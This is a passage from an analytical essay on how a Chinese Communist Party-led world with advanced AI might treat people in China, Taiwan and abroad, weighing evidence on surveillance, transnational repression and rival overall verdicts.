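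Political repression grew harsher over the same period. Weeks before the driving ban ended, police arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter, though later rulings shortened the sentence and she left prison in 2025.

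Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave up rules that mattered to the clergy and kept tight control of anything that might limit his power. A Party leader might similarly relax censorship of films, for example, but not of criticism of the leadership.

The comparison with Saudi Arabia has two weaknesses. The crown prince seems never to have cared much about religious conformity, whereas Xi has spent years promoting ideological conformity. Also, one reason the Saudi government gave women more freedom was that it wanted more workers to prepare for a future with less oil income. The share of Saudi women working or looking for work has risen from under 20% to about 35%. AI would remove this reason for loosening control.

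### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence about AI itself comes from its use by the Chinese police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether facial recognition reduces unrest, and whether police demand for it helps the industry. They compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies gave to facial-recognition companies.

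Local agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether a protest goes ahead but has nothing to do with local politics. They had an algorithm search combinations of 18 weather measures for those that best predicted unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that already had a lot of police AI.

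When a prefecture's stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Software has therefore already begun to replace some of the human enforcers that Amodei has in mind. Two years after winning a first contract from a place with recent unrest, a supplier of the technology had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50%. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

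The estimates are not very precise, and in some versions the main effect on unrest narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In the model's terms, their results suggest that AI lowers both p and c. They did not test whether officials in the calmer places went on to tolerate more criticism, which would have been the best test of Delaney's prediction. But officials who feel threatened evidently buy more surveillance, and the study shows no sign of them giving it up once things are calm.

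### Richer and stricter since 2012

The Party has not relaxed its control as China has grown richer since 2012. GDP per person roughly doubled, from about US$6,300 in 2012 to US$13,300 in 2024. Over the same years the Party issued Document No. 9, interned Uyghurs, restricted churches and mosques, and ended organised opposition in Hong Kong, which was already rich. In July 2015 police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and their associates. A law that took effect in 2017 put foreign charities under police supervision.

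But incomes grew even faster between 1992 and 2008, when controls on private life, travel and the press mostly loosened. The obvious difference is who led the Party. Xi and his colleagues may also have felt less safe than their predecessors, even though the country was richer. They took office soon after uprisings toppled several Arab rulers, and in the middle of a scandal over Bo Xilai, a powerful rival for the top leadership. The record since 2012 therefore shows growing wealth is not enough to soften the regime. It is much weaker evidence of how the Party would behave if it were completely secure, which it has never been.

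### How far the state depends on workers

The Chinese state relies less on taxing work than most rich countries do. In 2024 personal income tax raised about 1.45 trillion yuan, less than 7% of the 22 trillion yuan in the government's main budget. Most earners owe none. Employers and workers also paid more than 8 trillion yuan in social insurance contributions, which go into separate funds for pensions and health care. Income tax and these contributions together make up roughly a quarter of the state's total income, including those funds, land sales and the profits of state companies. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, they make up about half of tax revenue.

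But the state depends on workers more than that share suggests. Its largest tax, value-added tax, falls mainly on what people buy, which most people pay for with their wages. If AI replaced most workers, the government would lose much of this revenue along with the insurance contributions, and would have to tax AI companies or take them over.

Local governments have already lived on a kind of rent, the sale of rights to use land, which earned them 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 but 4.9 trillion in 2024. The experience is not encouraging, because in the 2000s officials often took farmland from villagers for little compensation and sold it to developers for far more. Villagers protested, and Beijing eventually tightened the rules on compensation, which it might not have done without the protests.

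Losing workers' taxes would be more of a financial problem for the Party than a political one, since Chinese taxpayers have never had much political say in return. Their leverage comes from the growth their work produces and the trouble they can cause when jobs disappear, and AI could take away both.

### Could AI make the Party less safe?

AI could threaten the Party, although this section has so far assumed that AI would protect it. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that no state can hold to account. Veitch considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable as democracies, and compares AI to a market crash or air pollution, which even the strictest government cannot keep out.

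He offers little evidence about authoritarian states, and the Party can close an AI company. But China's security minister, Chen Yixin, has published a long list of his own worries about AI, and leaders who believe they are in danger will act on that belief whether or not they are right.

The more serious danger to the regime may come from the AI systems that protect it. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He raises this as a threat to democracies, but it applies at least as much to dictators. To overthrow a ruler today, plotters usually have to win over many officers, any of whom might betray them. If a dozen engineers ran the drones, the plotters would need only those engineers. A hacker might even take over the whole force in one night, which would be impossible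 with two million soldiers.

A ruler could respond by dividing control among several teams, requiring several people to approve each order, and using AI to watch them all. These precautions might work, but a ruler who needed them would not feel very secure.

### Rivals inside the Party

Even if AI made protest hopeless, dictators could still be removed by insiders, which has historically been the greater danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth.

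Several rivalries would survive even if the Party controlled the world:

- Xi has named no successor. Anyone who hopes to follow him has reason to weaken the other candidates.
- The army, the police and the intelligence services would each want to control the most capable AI systems.
- Provinces and ministries would compete for data centres, electricity and chips, which would matter more than factories or tax revenue.
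- Officials and founders who run the AI would gain influence at the expense of those who rose through the older Party hierarchy.

Elite rivalry can lead to repression of people who have no part in it. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, explains why about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. Free markets created new business owners and opposition figures, who alarmed the old elite. Dictators who depended on that elite's support cracked down on outsiders to reassure it. In Mexico, for example, presidents turned on an opposition they had tolerated for years.

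Kaire expects this to happen only where the elite is strong. China's elite looks weak after Xi's purges, so he probably has little need to repress anyone on its behalf. Xi has also put a close ally in charge of the Party commission that oversees science and technology, and the state favours AI companies that follow his priorities. Kaire suspects that the leaders of these companies could become a new base of support for Xi, but says it is too early to know. A successor with weaker control over the Party might have to bargain with both the old elite and the new one.

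Better surveillance would not necessarily reassure a suspicious leader. Suppose that 10,000 of the Party's 100 million members were plotting against him, and that an AI system classified 99% of people correctly. It would find 9,900 of the plotters, but it would also flag about a million loyal members, so more than 99 of every 100 people on its list would be innocent. A calm leader would use the list as a starting point for investigation, but Stalin or Mao would probably have assumed that everyone on it was a traitor.

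## Taiwan, emigrants and other populations outside the mainland

About five-sixths of the world's people live outside China, so the Party's record on the mainland leaves out most of those whose lives a Party-led world might change. The Party claims Taiwan as its own territory and pursues some emigrants individually. It deals with most other people abroad only through trade or their governments. It generally seems to demand less of people the further they are from its power, but there is also less evidence about those further away.

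### The shrinking offer to Taiwan

The Chinese government has set out its terms for Taiwan in three white papers. *The Taiwan Question and Reunification of China* (1993, text from China Daily) promised that after unification Taiwan would have its own legislature and independent courts and could keep its army, and that the mainland would send no troops or administrators. *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue* (Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, 2000) repeated the pledge about troops and administrators.

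*The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), the third paper from the same two offices, leaves out that pledge. It also omits the promise that Taiwan could run its own political and military affairs, as the Lowy Institute's *China’s Taiwan policy new era* points out. Beijing still offers "a high degree of autonomy", but only if China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" are guaranteed. Taiwanese people who support reunification would be "the masters of the region", but the government did not explain what status everyone else would have.

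China's economy was about twice the size of Taiwan's in 1993 and more than 20 times the size in 2022. As in Hong Kong, the Party became less accommodating as it grew stronger. But Taiwan also changed. In 1993 its ruling party still regarded the island as part of China. Now just 2.5% of its people identify as only Chinese, though many more identify as both Chinese and Taiwanese.

### Plans for governing the island

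In August 2022 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, told French television that "we will re-educate" the Taiwanese after unification, and predicted that they would "become patriots again" (Taipei Times, 2022). South China Morning Post's *Chinese envoy to France Lu Shaye doubles down on Taiwan ‘re-education’* reports that he repeated the idea in a second interview. Lu often went further than his superiors, and Beijing quickly distanced itself from him when he questioned the sovereignty of former Soviet states in 2023. It does not seem to have done so over his remarks on Taiwan, and China's ambassador to Australia made a milder version of the same point.

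Official plans are vaguer. China Daily's *Benefits of reunification envisioned* (2025) summarises three articles about life after unification that the Taiwan Affairs Office published in October 2025. The articles promise cheaper goods, better infrastructure and more money for health care, because Taiwan would no longer need a defence budget. "Patriots", the word Beijing also uses for the candidates it allows in Hong Kong, would administer the island.

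In August 2024 a planning institute at Xiamen University posted *Start Taiwan Takeover Preparations as Soon as Possible*, which soon disappeared from the Chinese internet. The institute's researchers thought that Hong Kong's arrangements had failed and that Taiwan should be fully integrated from the start. They wanted Beijing to set up a shadow government, ready to enter Taiwan at any time, and a test zone on the mainland coast. Officials would use the zone to practise running the island and to try out policies on issues from school textbooks to whether to keep elections.

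The Lowy Institute's *After annexation*, a 2026 study by Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette, reviews what mainland scholars wrote about ruling Taiwan between 2019 and 2025. The scholars disagree about the legal form of Chinese rule, but they generally agree that Beijing could revoke any autonomy it granted. Many want a security crackdown first, followed by loyalty tests for officials and teachers, and then decades of work to change how Taiwanese people see themselves. Zhou Yezhong, of Wuhan University's law school, compared the task to denazification in Germany. He would bar supporters of independence from public office, but might pardon officials who proved their loyalty by working against the independence movement.

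None of these proposals is official policy. Scholars in China can't publish everything they think about Taiwan, and some may be competing to sound tough. But the proposals closely resemble what Beijing has already done in Hong Kong, which makes them more believable.

It is much harder to estimate how many people would suffer. In late 2025 mainland police opened a criminal case against Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator, for secession. The Taiwan Affairs Office said such cases concern only "a very small number" of diehards (translated in Connell 2025, *Weekly PRC Media Review*). The Lowy Institute expects repression on a larger scale than in Xinjiang. It notes that about 1.3 million Taiwanese adults want to declare independence immediately, and that about 6.5 million voters identify with the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing calls separatist.

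Those figures show how many people hold views the Party dislikes, not how many it would imprison. If Beijing arrested people in Taiwan at the rate it has for security offences in Hong Kong, the total would be about 1,200. At the 2018 detention rate in Xinjiang, roughly one minority adult in eight, it would be about 2.4 million. After a negotiated surrender, a total closer to the Hong Kong figure seems more likely, because mass internment would wreck an economy that Beijing wants to use. After an invasion, with armed resistance and many weapons in private hands, the number could be far higher.

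The plans to change Taiwanese identity seem to come from the conformity motive, but some of their supporters give security reasons. Two of the scholars, Xue Yonghui and Yao Zehao, argue that without a shared identity, unification would be unstable and separatism would return. As with the ethnic unity law, AI might remove that fear without removing the other justification, national rejuvenation, which also appears in the 2022 white paper.

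### Critics and emigrants abroad

*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a Freedom House report, counts 1,375 physical incidents between 2014 and 2025 in which governments pursued critics abroad, including assaults, kidnappings, detentions and unlawful deportations. China was responsible for 319, more than any other country, according to *‘Escalating efforts’*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that such allegations were fabricated.

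The 319 incidents in 12 years are few compared with the more than ten million people who have emigrated from China. But the total is an undercount, because many cases never become public and it excludes threats made online or through relatives. A single event may account for an eighth of the total. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for over a decade. Freedom House appears to have counted each man separately, since it recorded 48 unlawful deportations worldwide that year.

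Other countries had offered to take the men. A Thai deputy foreign minister said that sending them to China had avoided "retaliation from China". The Party often relies on foreign governments in this way. In 2026 Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur writer with American citizenship, went to Malaysia to launch a book about the repression of Uyghurs. Malaysian officers held him at Kuala Lumpur airport for more than 15 hours and then deported him. Idris blames pressure from Beijing, and says a contact in Malaysia confirmed it.

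Beijing can also pressure emigrants through their families. Police visit parents in China and tell them to make a son or daughter stop protesting in London or Toronto. The journalists' network and its partners interviewed more than 100 targets of Chinese pressure in 23 countries and found that the methods included threats to relatives. This takes very few resources, and foreign police can do almost nothing to stop it.

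Hong Kong's authorities act more openly. They first offered rewards for eight activists abroad in July 2023. They added five that December, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US, UK condemn Hong Kong’s national security arrest warrants* (2023), and six more a year later. The Star's *Hong Kong issues arrest warrants for 19 overseas activists* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the authorities issued warrants for 19 people connected with an unofficial "Hong Kong Parliament" and offered new rewards for 15 of them. In two years they had offered rewards of between HK$200,000 and HK$1 million (about US$25,000 to US$127,000) for 34 people.

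The bounties are unlikely to lead to the capture of activists in cities like London, but the warrants make travel dangerous and cut people off from home. Hong Kong authorities have also cancelled passports and banned financial dealings with some of those wanted. In 2025 they charged activist Anna Kwok's father with trying to handle her funds. The targets include a US citizen, Gong Sasha, and an Australian academic, Feng Chongyi, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong escalates pressure on overseas activists with passport cancellations, financial bans* (2025). Holding a foreign passport therefore doesn't keep someone off the wanted list, though in most democracies it still protects them from arrest.

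Some local Chinese police forces have set up offices abroad without the host country's permission. By the end of 2022 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders had counted 102 of these in 53 countries. Beijing described them as volunteer centres that helped emigrants with paperwork such as driving licences. That was probably the main work of many offices, but the group found official Chinese accounts of some helping to persuade suspects to return to China. In December 2024 a man pleaded guilty in New York to acting as an illegal agent of China by helping to open an office in Manhattan. Several governments closed the offices they found.

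### The ethnic unity law outside China

On paper, the 2026 ethnic unity law applies to everyone in the world. Under Article 63, organisations and individuals outside China who undermine ethnic unity are to face legal responsibility "according to law". The article sets no penalty, so its effect depends on other Chinese laws.

In *Extraterritorial criminal liability*, the legal scholar Donald Clarke offers two readings of Article 63. He explains that China's criminal code already covers some acts by foreigners abroad, but exempts acts that are legal where they happen. Suppose a Swiss citizen gives a speech in Geneva attacking the closure of Mongolian-language schools. If Article 63 only restates existing law, the exemption still protects the speaker, but if it overrides the exemption, the speaker could face prosecution on a later visit to Shanghai.

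Clarke finds the second reading more reasonable, since otherwise the article would have little point. But another specialist, Jeremy Daum, replied that prosecutors could already get around the exemption by arguing that the speech had effects inside China. If Daum is right, the new law matters more as a warning than as a change in legal power. On 24 June 2026 Hu Weilie, a deputy justice minister, defended Article 63 as lawful and in line with international practice, and called reports of "long-arm jurisdiction" a smear.

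Any state may pass laws about conduct abroad, but international law forbids it to enforce them in another country without that country's consent. Cheng (2026), in *China’s Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, argues that Article 63 works mainly by frightening people into silence. Courts elsewhere can also refuse to cooperate. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Liu v. Poland* that Poland could not extradite a man to China based on informal assurances about his treatment. Both protections require a government willing and able to refuse Beijing's demands.

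Chinese citizens who go home have neither. Voice for Tibet's *China’s legal warfare against Tibet and the threat beyond its borders* reports that two students expressed solidarity with Tibetans while in Europe and Australia, and that China imprisoned them when they returned.

### Trade and technology

Most foreigners never discuss Tibet in public and have no relatives in China. The Party affects them mainly when it wants something from their government. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which is independent of the state, gave its peace prize to the imprisoned Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo. Beijing froze relations with Norway for six years and obstructed its salmon exports. To end the dispute, Norway's government declared that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests.

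Australia held out better. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, Beijing restricted imports of its barley, wine, coal and other goods. The Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, including some about unfriendly news reports and think-tank research. Australian exporters found other buyers for much of what they had sold to China, and Beijing had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. A country would be in a much weaker position if China were its only supplier of advanced AI.

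Democracies use trade this way too. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president. The Party's demands stand out for how often they concern what private citizens of other countries say about China.

China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. The buyers are usually governments that use it for their own purposes. Uganda's police, for example, bought a Huawei camera network in 2019 and used it to find people who had joined opposition protests in 2020. Such sales make life worse for Ugandan dissidents, but they don't bring them under the Party's control.

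Ryan and colleagues also found that China wants to use its minority-language models to monitor opinion in countries along the Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The targets are speakers of languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, so this is mainly an extension of policy at home. But the same software could be used to monitor other people, because a model that police in north-east China use to read Korean can also be used to read what people write in Seoul.

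Fishing is an example of harm unrelated to ideology. Chinese companies and research institutes have built AI platforms that help fleets decide where to fish. Ryan and colleagues describe two of them, Fish Eagle, used off West Africa, and Sea Eagle, used for tuna in the Pacific. They identified several Chinese vessels with such systems in the waters of countries including Mauritania and Vanuatu, where Chinese boats have often been linked to illegal fishing. One of the vessels had itself been implicated in an incident.

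That is weak evidence that AI has increased illegal fishing, and European fleets also fish off West Africa with equipment that local crews can't afford. But the Chinese state supports its fleet, and a Mauritanian who comes home with an empty canoe has no way to complain to the Party. If AI gave Chinese companies a similar advantage in farming, mining and manufacturing, many people could lose their livelihoods even if no one in Beijing wished them harm.

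Cheap AI models could create a different kind of dependence. *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing, urges China to win over developing countries with low prices and open models. Di compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". He wants the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and to accept losses if necessary, in a spirit of "land-grabbing".

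Di is an academic who often talks to officials, so his essay is better evidence of what they hear than of what they have decided. He wants markets and data, and does not propose converting anyone to socialism. Open models also give Beijing little power to coerce, because it cannot take back weights that a Kenyan company has already downloaded. Beijing would gain much more leverage if customers came to depend on Chinese data centres, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

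The essay is bleaker, as Di expects AI to divide humanity into people who control it and people it controls, with the second group poor, sickly and living in a carefully designed illusion. He suggests judging whether a country is really socialist by how far apart the two groups live. He applies that test within nations and does not discuss what a country that controls AI would owe people in countries that don't.

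### What the Party wants from the world

Scholars who study the Party's foreign policy disagree about how much it would demand of other countries if it had the power. In *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued that Beijing mainly wants an international environment in which its own rule is safe. In her account, it defends other autocracies from criticism and sells them technology, but it is not trying to impose its system on democracies, and it deals readily with elected governments that respect its interests.

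In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used Party documents and China's conduct to argue that Beijing has been trying since the end of the Cold War to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then globally. He expects it to seek dominance over its neighbours and partial hegemony over much of the developing world. Nadège Rolland, another specialist, has described Beijing's goal as a loose hegemony in which other countries keep their own systems but defer to China.

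The two sides differ less than their conclusions suggest. Neither thinks the Party wants to govern Brazil or make Brazilians study Xi's ideas. They disagree mainly about whether the Party's aims grow with its power. Doshi thinks they do, and dates the big expansions to the financial crisis of 2008 and to 2016, when Brexit and Trump's election convinced Chinese leaders that the West was declining. If he is right, Beijing's restraint today is weak evidence of what it would do without rivals. The shrinking offer to Taiwan fits his argument. Weiss's argument is also worrying, because a Party that feels threatened by a book launch in Kuala Lumpur would need to silence many people before it felt safe.

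Beijing rejects hegemony. Since 2021 Xi has announced four global initiatives, on development, security, civilisation and, in September 2025, governance. They call for sovereign equality, non-interference, more help for poor countries and respect for different political systems. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America welcome this because they are tired of lectures and interventions from the West. China's record gives some support to its stance against hegemony. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several.

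China tends to set aside the principle of equality in disputes with smaller countries. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines over China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing dismissed the ruling as waste paper. Non-interference is fairly recent. Under Mao, the Party armed communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and elsewhere, and later supported the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. It largely stopped doing this after 1978, when Deng wanted trade and good relations with China's neighbours. The Party now tends to offer its methods as an example. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Global Implications of China’s “Ethnic Unity” Law* quotes a member of a Chinese state advisory body who recommends the law as a model for other countries.

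### How far the Party's demands would reach

If AI only made the Party secure at home, most foreigners would notice little difference. Emigrants would be worse off, because software could read their posts in any language and match them to their families in China. Taiwan might be no easier to conquer than it is now.

If the Party led the strongest of several powers, Taiwan would be in the most danger, since fewer countries would be willing to defend it. Other countries would most likely defer to Beijing. Their governments would avoid receiving the Dalai Lama and would send more of the people Beijing wanted back to China. Newspapers and universities that relied on Chinese money or technology would be careful about what they published. Most countries would still choose their own leaders and make their own laws on everything the Party did not care about. Rival powers would give them some room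 to refuse Beijing's demands, as other buyers did for Australia when China restricted imports of its goods.

There is the least evidence about how the Party would treat foreigners if it controlled the whole world. It might still leave most of them alone, because it has shown little interest in how they live and would gain little from governing them directly. But some of its restraint today comes from the difficulty of administering foreigners and the certainty that other powers would resist, and AI could remove both. If the Party allowed free elections, voters might choose a government that defied Beijing. It solved that problem in Hong Kong by vetting the candidates, and it could do the same in other countries while letting them keep their languages, religions and most of their laws.

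Even if the Party left people outside China alone, they might not get a share of the wealth. The Party promises common prosperity to Chinese people, and most estimates put China's foreign aid well below 0.1% of its national income, compared with about 0.3% for rich Western donors in 2024. A much richer China could end extreme poverty everywhere for a tiny fraction of its income, and might do so for prestige. But wealth would not protect the Party's critics. Idris could fly home to Washington after Malaysia deported him, but if the Party controlled the world, no government could offer him refuge.

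## Overall judgements of a Party-led future

Writers who have judged a Party-led future as a whole disagree widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it would be a disaster for freedom. Delaney expects most people to live fairly well but humanity to lose most of what it might have achieved. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown a Party-led future would be much worse than an American-led one. Others worry more about a small chance of something terrible than about the typical outcome. All of them assume that the AI would obey its owners. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with humans losing control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter who had been ahead.

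### A disaster for freedom

Aschenbrenner's case, made in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, starts with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, which he attributes to technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile left.

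Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator could replace police and soldiers with robots that always obey, and use lie detectors to find disloyal citizens. Coups and uprisings would no longer threaten the regime, and the Party could enforce its version of the truth "totally and completely". He points to Mao's death toll, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. He admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the risk is too great to take.

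The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. In a November 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss a more basic limit. A state that threatens a nuclear-armed rival's territory or the survival of its government risks nuclear war, however rich it is. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has not sent troops to fight Russia in Ukraine.

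Rivals might also catch up. According to a January 2026 Lowy Institute article, Chinese developers can be expected to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. American developers, with far more hardware, would presumably follow a Chinese leader at least as closely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the current gap at two to three months, well below the American government's estimate of eight months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI were improving itself very fast. That is possible, but the leader would also have to build and deploy the new weapons in that time.

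His claim about life inside China does not depend on the Party gaining a decisive advantage, because the Party could build police robots even if it came second in the AI race. An American victory would not prevent this part of the disaster unless the United States then overthrew the Party or denied it the technology.

### Comfortable lives, lost potential

Delaney forecasts fairly high welfare, partly because he hopes a secure Party would relax. He also thinks superintelligence could run a planned economy without causing another Great Leap Forward. He still prefers an American lead because of his argument about moral discovery.

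Delaney forecasts high welfare despite the Party's treatment of minorities, which seems to count heavily against that forecast. He argues that a future controlled by the Party could contain trillions of people, some of them digital, and that the vast majority would be culturally Han. The Party might have assimilated the minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settled space and created digital minds. The persecution of minorities in this century, which he calls deeply tragic, would then have little effect on total welfare.

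This is the weakest part of his argument. Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims would indeed be about 0.001% of a trillion people, but the same calculation makes almost any crime against people alive today negligible, because all eight billion of them would be less than 1% of a trillion.

In this argument, forced assimilation also counts as a solution. Few Uyghurs would be left to persecute because they had already been forcibly assimilated, and average welfare would look better partly because the victims were no longer counted in it. Delaney doesn't endorse this outcome, and says anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should judge such a future considerably worse, but his forecast still relies on this reasoning.

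A vast future could also make persecution matter more. If the Party ruled a trillion people and persecuted 1% of them, it would have ten billion victims, more than the number of people alive today. Being Han would not guarantee safety, since most Falun Gong practitioners and most victims of the Cultural Revolution were Han. The important number is the share of people the Party would persecute, which would not fall to zero if today's minorities disappeared.

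Delaney's claim about lost potential depends on comparing the Party's future with an open, pluralist one, which an American lead might not produce. One commenter on his essay expects any very advanced economy to run on copies of a single AI, or on systems that share its values, because that would be most efficient. If so, much of today's pluralism would disappear whichever country led.

### An unproven difference

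*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy either. Preserving it would require a superintelligence that is accountable to democratic institutions, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Even if it is, voters could not hold the development process to account if a government built the system in a hurry to beat China.

The June 2026 post on whether China would win the race reaches a similar verdict by comparing how the two governments behave now. Its author was struck by Shih's argument that the Party would watch for dangerous AI, and by how unequally the United States shares its wealth. The post concludes that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one. The author, a citizen of an American ally, would still slightly prefer the United States to win.

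Some people go further and argue that the Party would share wealth better. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the April 2025 forum debate, one commenter says that the gains from American productivity have gone mostly to the very rich, whereas China keeps its capitalists under control. The commenter considers fair distribution at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech. Another participant replies that Xi opposes "welfarism" and prefers stimulating industry to stimulating household spending, and thinks mass unemployment could push American voters towards a basic income within a few elections.

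China's record mostly supports the reply. The government pays farmers very small pensions, which gives little reason to expect it to share wealth equally. But the United States has not shared its wealth very equally either, and American voters have not yet demanded a basic income.

Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, complains that Americans run together three different fears:

- China might overthrow Western governments.
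- China might gain so much prestige that other countries copied its system.
- The Party might become too strong for anyone to overthrow.

Panickssery considers the fear of conquest unfounded. China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases. China spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and has settled most of its land borders by compromise. He also cites Henry Kissinger's view that Americans feel obliged to spread their values, whereas China does not seek converts. A participant in the 2025 debate argues from the same contrast that a country that believes its values are universal may be more likely to try to run the world, even if its values are better.

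Panickssery overstates the history when he writes that China has never attacked a country it does not border or tried to topple a foreign government covertly. In about 1411, a Ming fleet captured a ruler in Sri Lanka and took him to China, and under Mao the Party armed rebels in Malaya. His own addendum contains a stronger objection. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the threat from American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent. Countries may become aggressive once they are able to, which is close to Doshi's view of China.

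The sceptics' argument is weakest where it infers that an American-led future would differ little from a Party-led one because America might abuse this power too. An American president who wanted to rule forever would have to defeat the courts, the states, the press and the next election, obstacles that a Party leader does not face. The sceptics are right that an American-led future could be very bad, but they have not shown that it is as likely to be bad as a Party-led one.

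### Rare and terrible outcomes

Some people give most weight to outcomes that are unlikely but extremely bad. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a vast scale) argues that some futures could be far worse than typical ones, so preventing them may do more good than improving the typical future. These far worse futures could come about if, for example, a cruel or vengeful ruler gained control of powerful technology.

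In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, Althaus estimates that there is perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will hold a significant part of the universe and cause enormous suffering there indefinitely. Such a regime would not need to control everything. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, and on a naive projection they would hold a similar share of the future. He thinks most people in China, leaving aside political prisoners and Uyghurs, are probably doing fairly well, but he worries about regimes closer to the fanatical type that he and his co-authors later described.

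80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by Stephen Clare for a careers charity, estimates the chance that a totalitarian regime will entrench itself over roughly the next century. It multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it
- a 5% chance that they defeat their rivals and succeed

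The result is 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. The figure was 1 in 30,000 when Althaus read the profile. This ninetyfold change shows how little evidence there is for such estimates. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the profile also cites, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

None of these figures is specific to the Party. If the Party already led the world and had the technology, the chance would be much higher than 0.3%, because the 25% for technology would no longer apply and the 5% includes defeating rivals, which the Party would already have done.

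The weakest step is the comparison with other possible leaders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst outcome is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. If it had a 2% chance of happening under the Party and a 1% chance under anyone else, the extra percentage point would matter more than all the Party's policies on things like pensions or mosques. If the chances were equal, the worst outcome would give no reason to prefer one leader to another. A commenter in the 2025 debate expects a Chinese lead to make both vast suffering and a benevolent ruler more likely. That seems plausible, because one person's character would matter more under the Party, but nobody knows how large the difference is.

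### Where the verdicts really differ

| Verdict | What matters most | What today's leaders show | Must it be permanent? | Must control be total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster for freedom | Liberty, and being able to correct mistakes | A good deal about how the Party would rule | No, but permanence makes it far worse | Only for people outside China |
| Comfort, but most value lost | Welfare, and the best achievable future | Less than the system of government does | Yes | Nearly, or others could make the moral progress |
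| Difference small or unproven | Varies; for some, fair shares of wealth | Little, unless compared with America's leaders | No | No |
| Rare extremes | Avoiding vast suffering | Little, since one terrible successor is enough | Yes | No, a large share of the future is enough |

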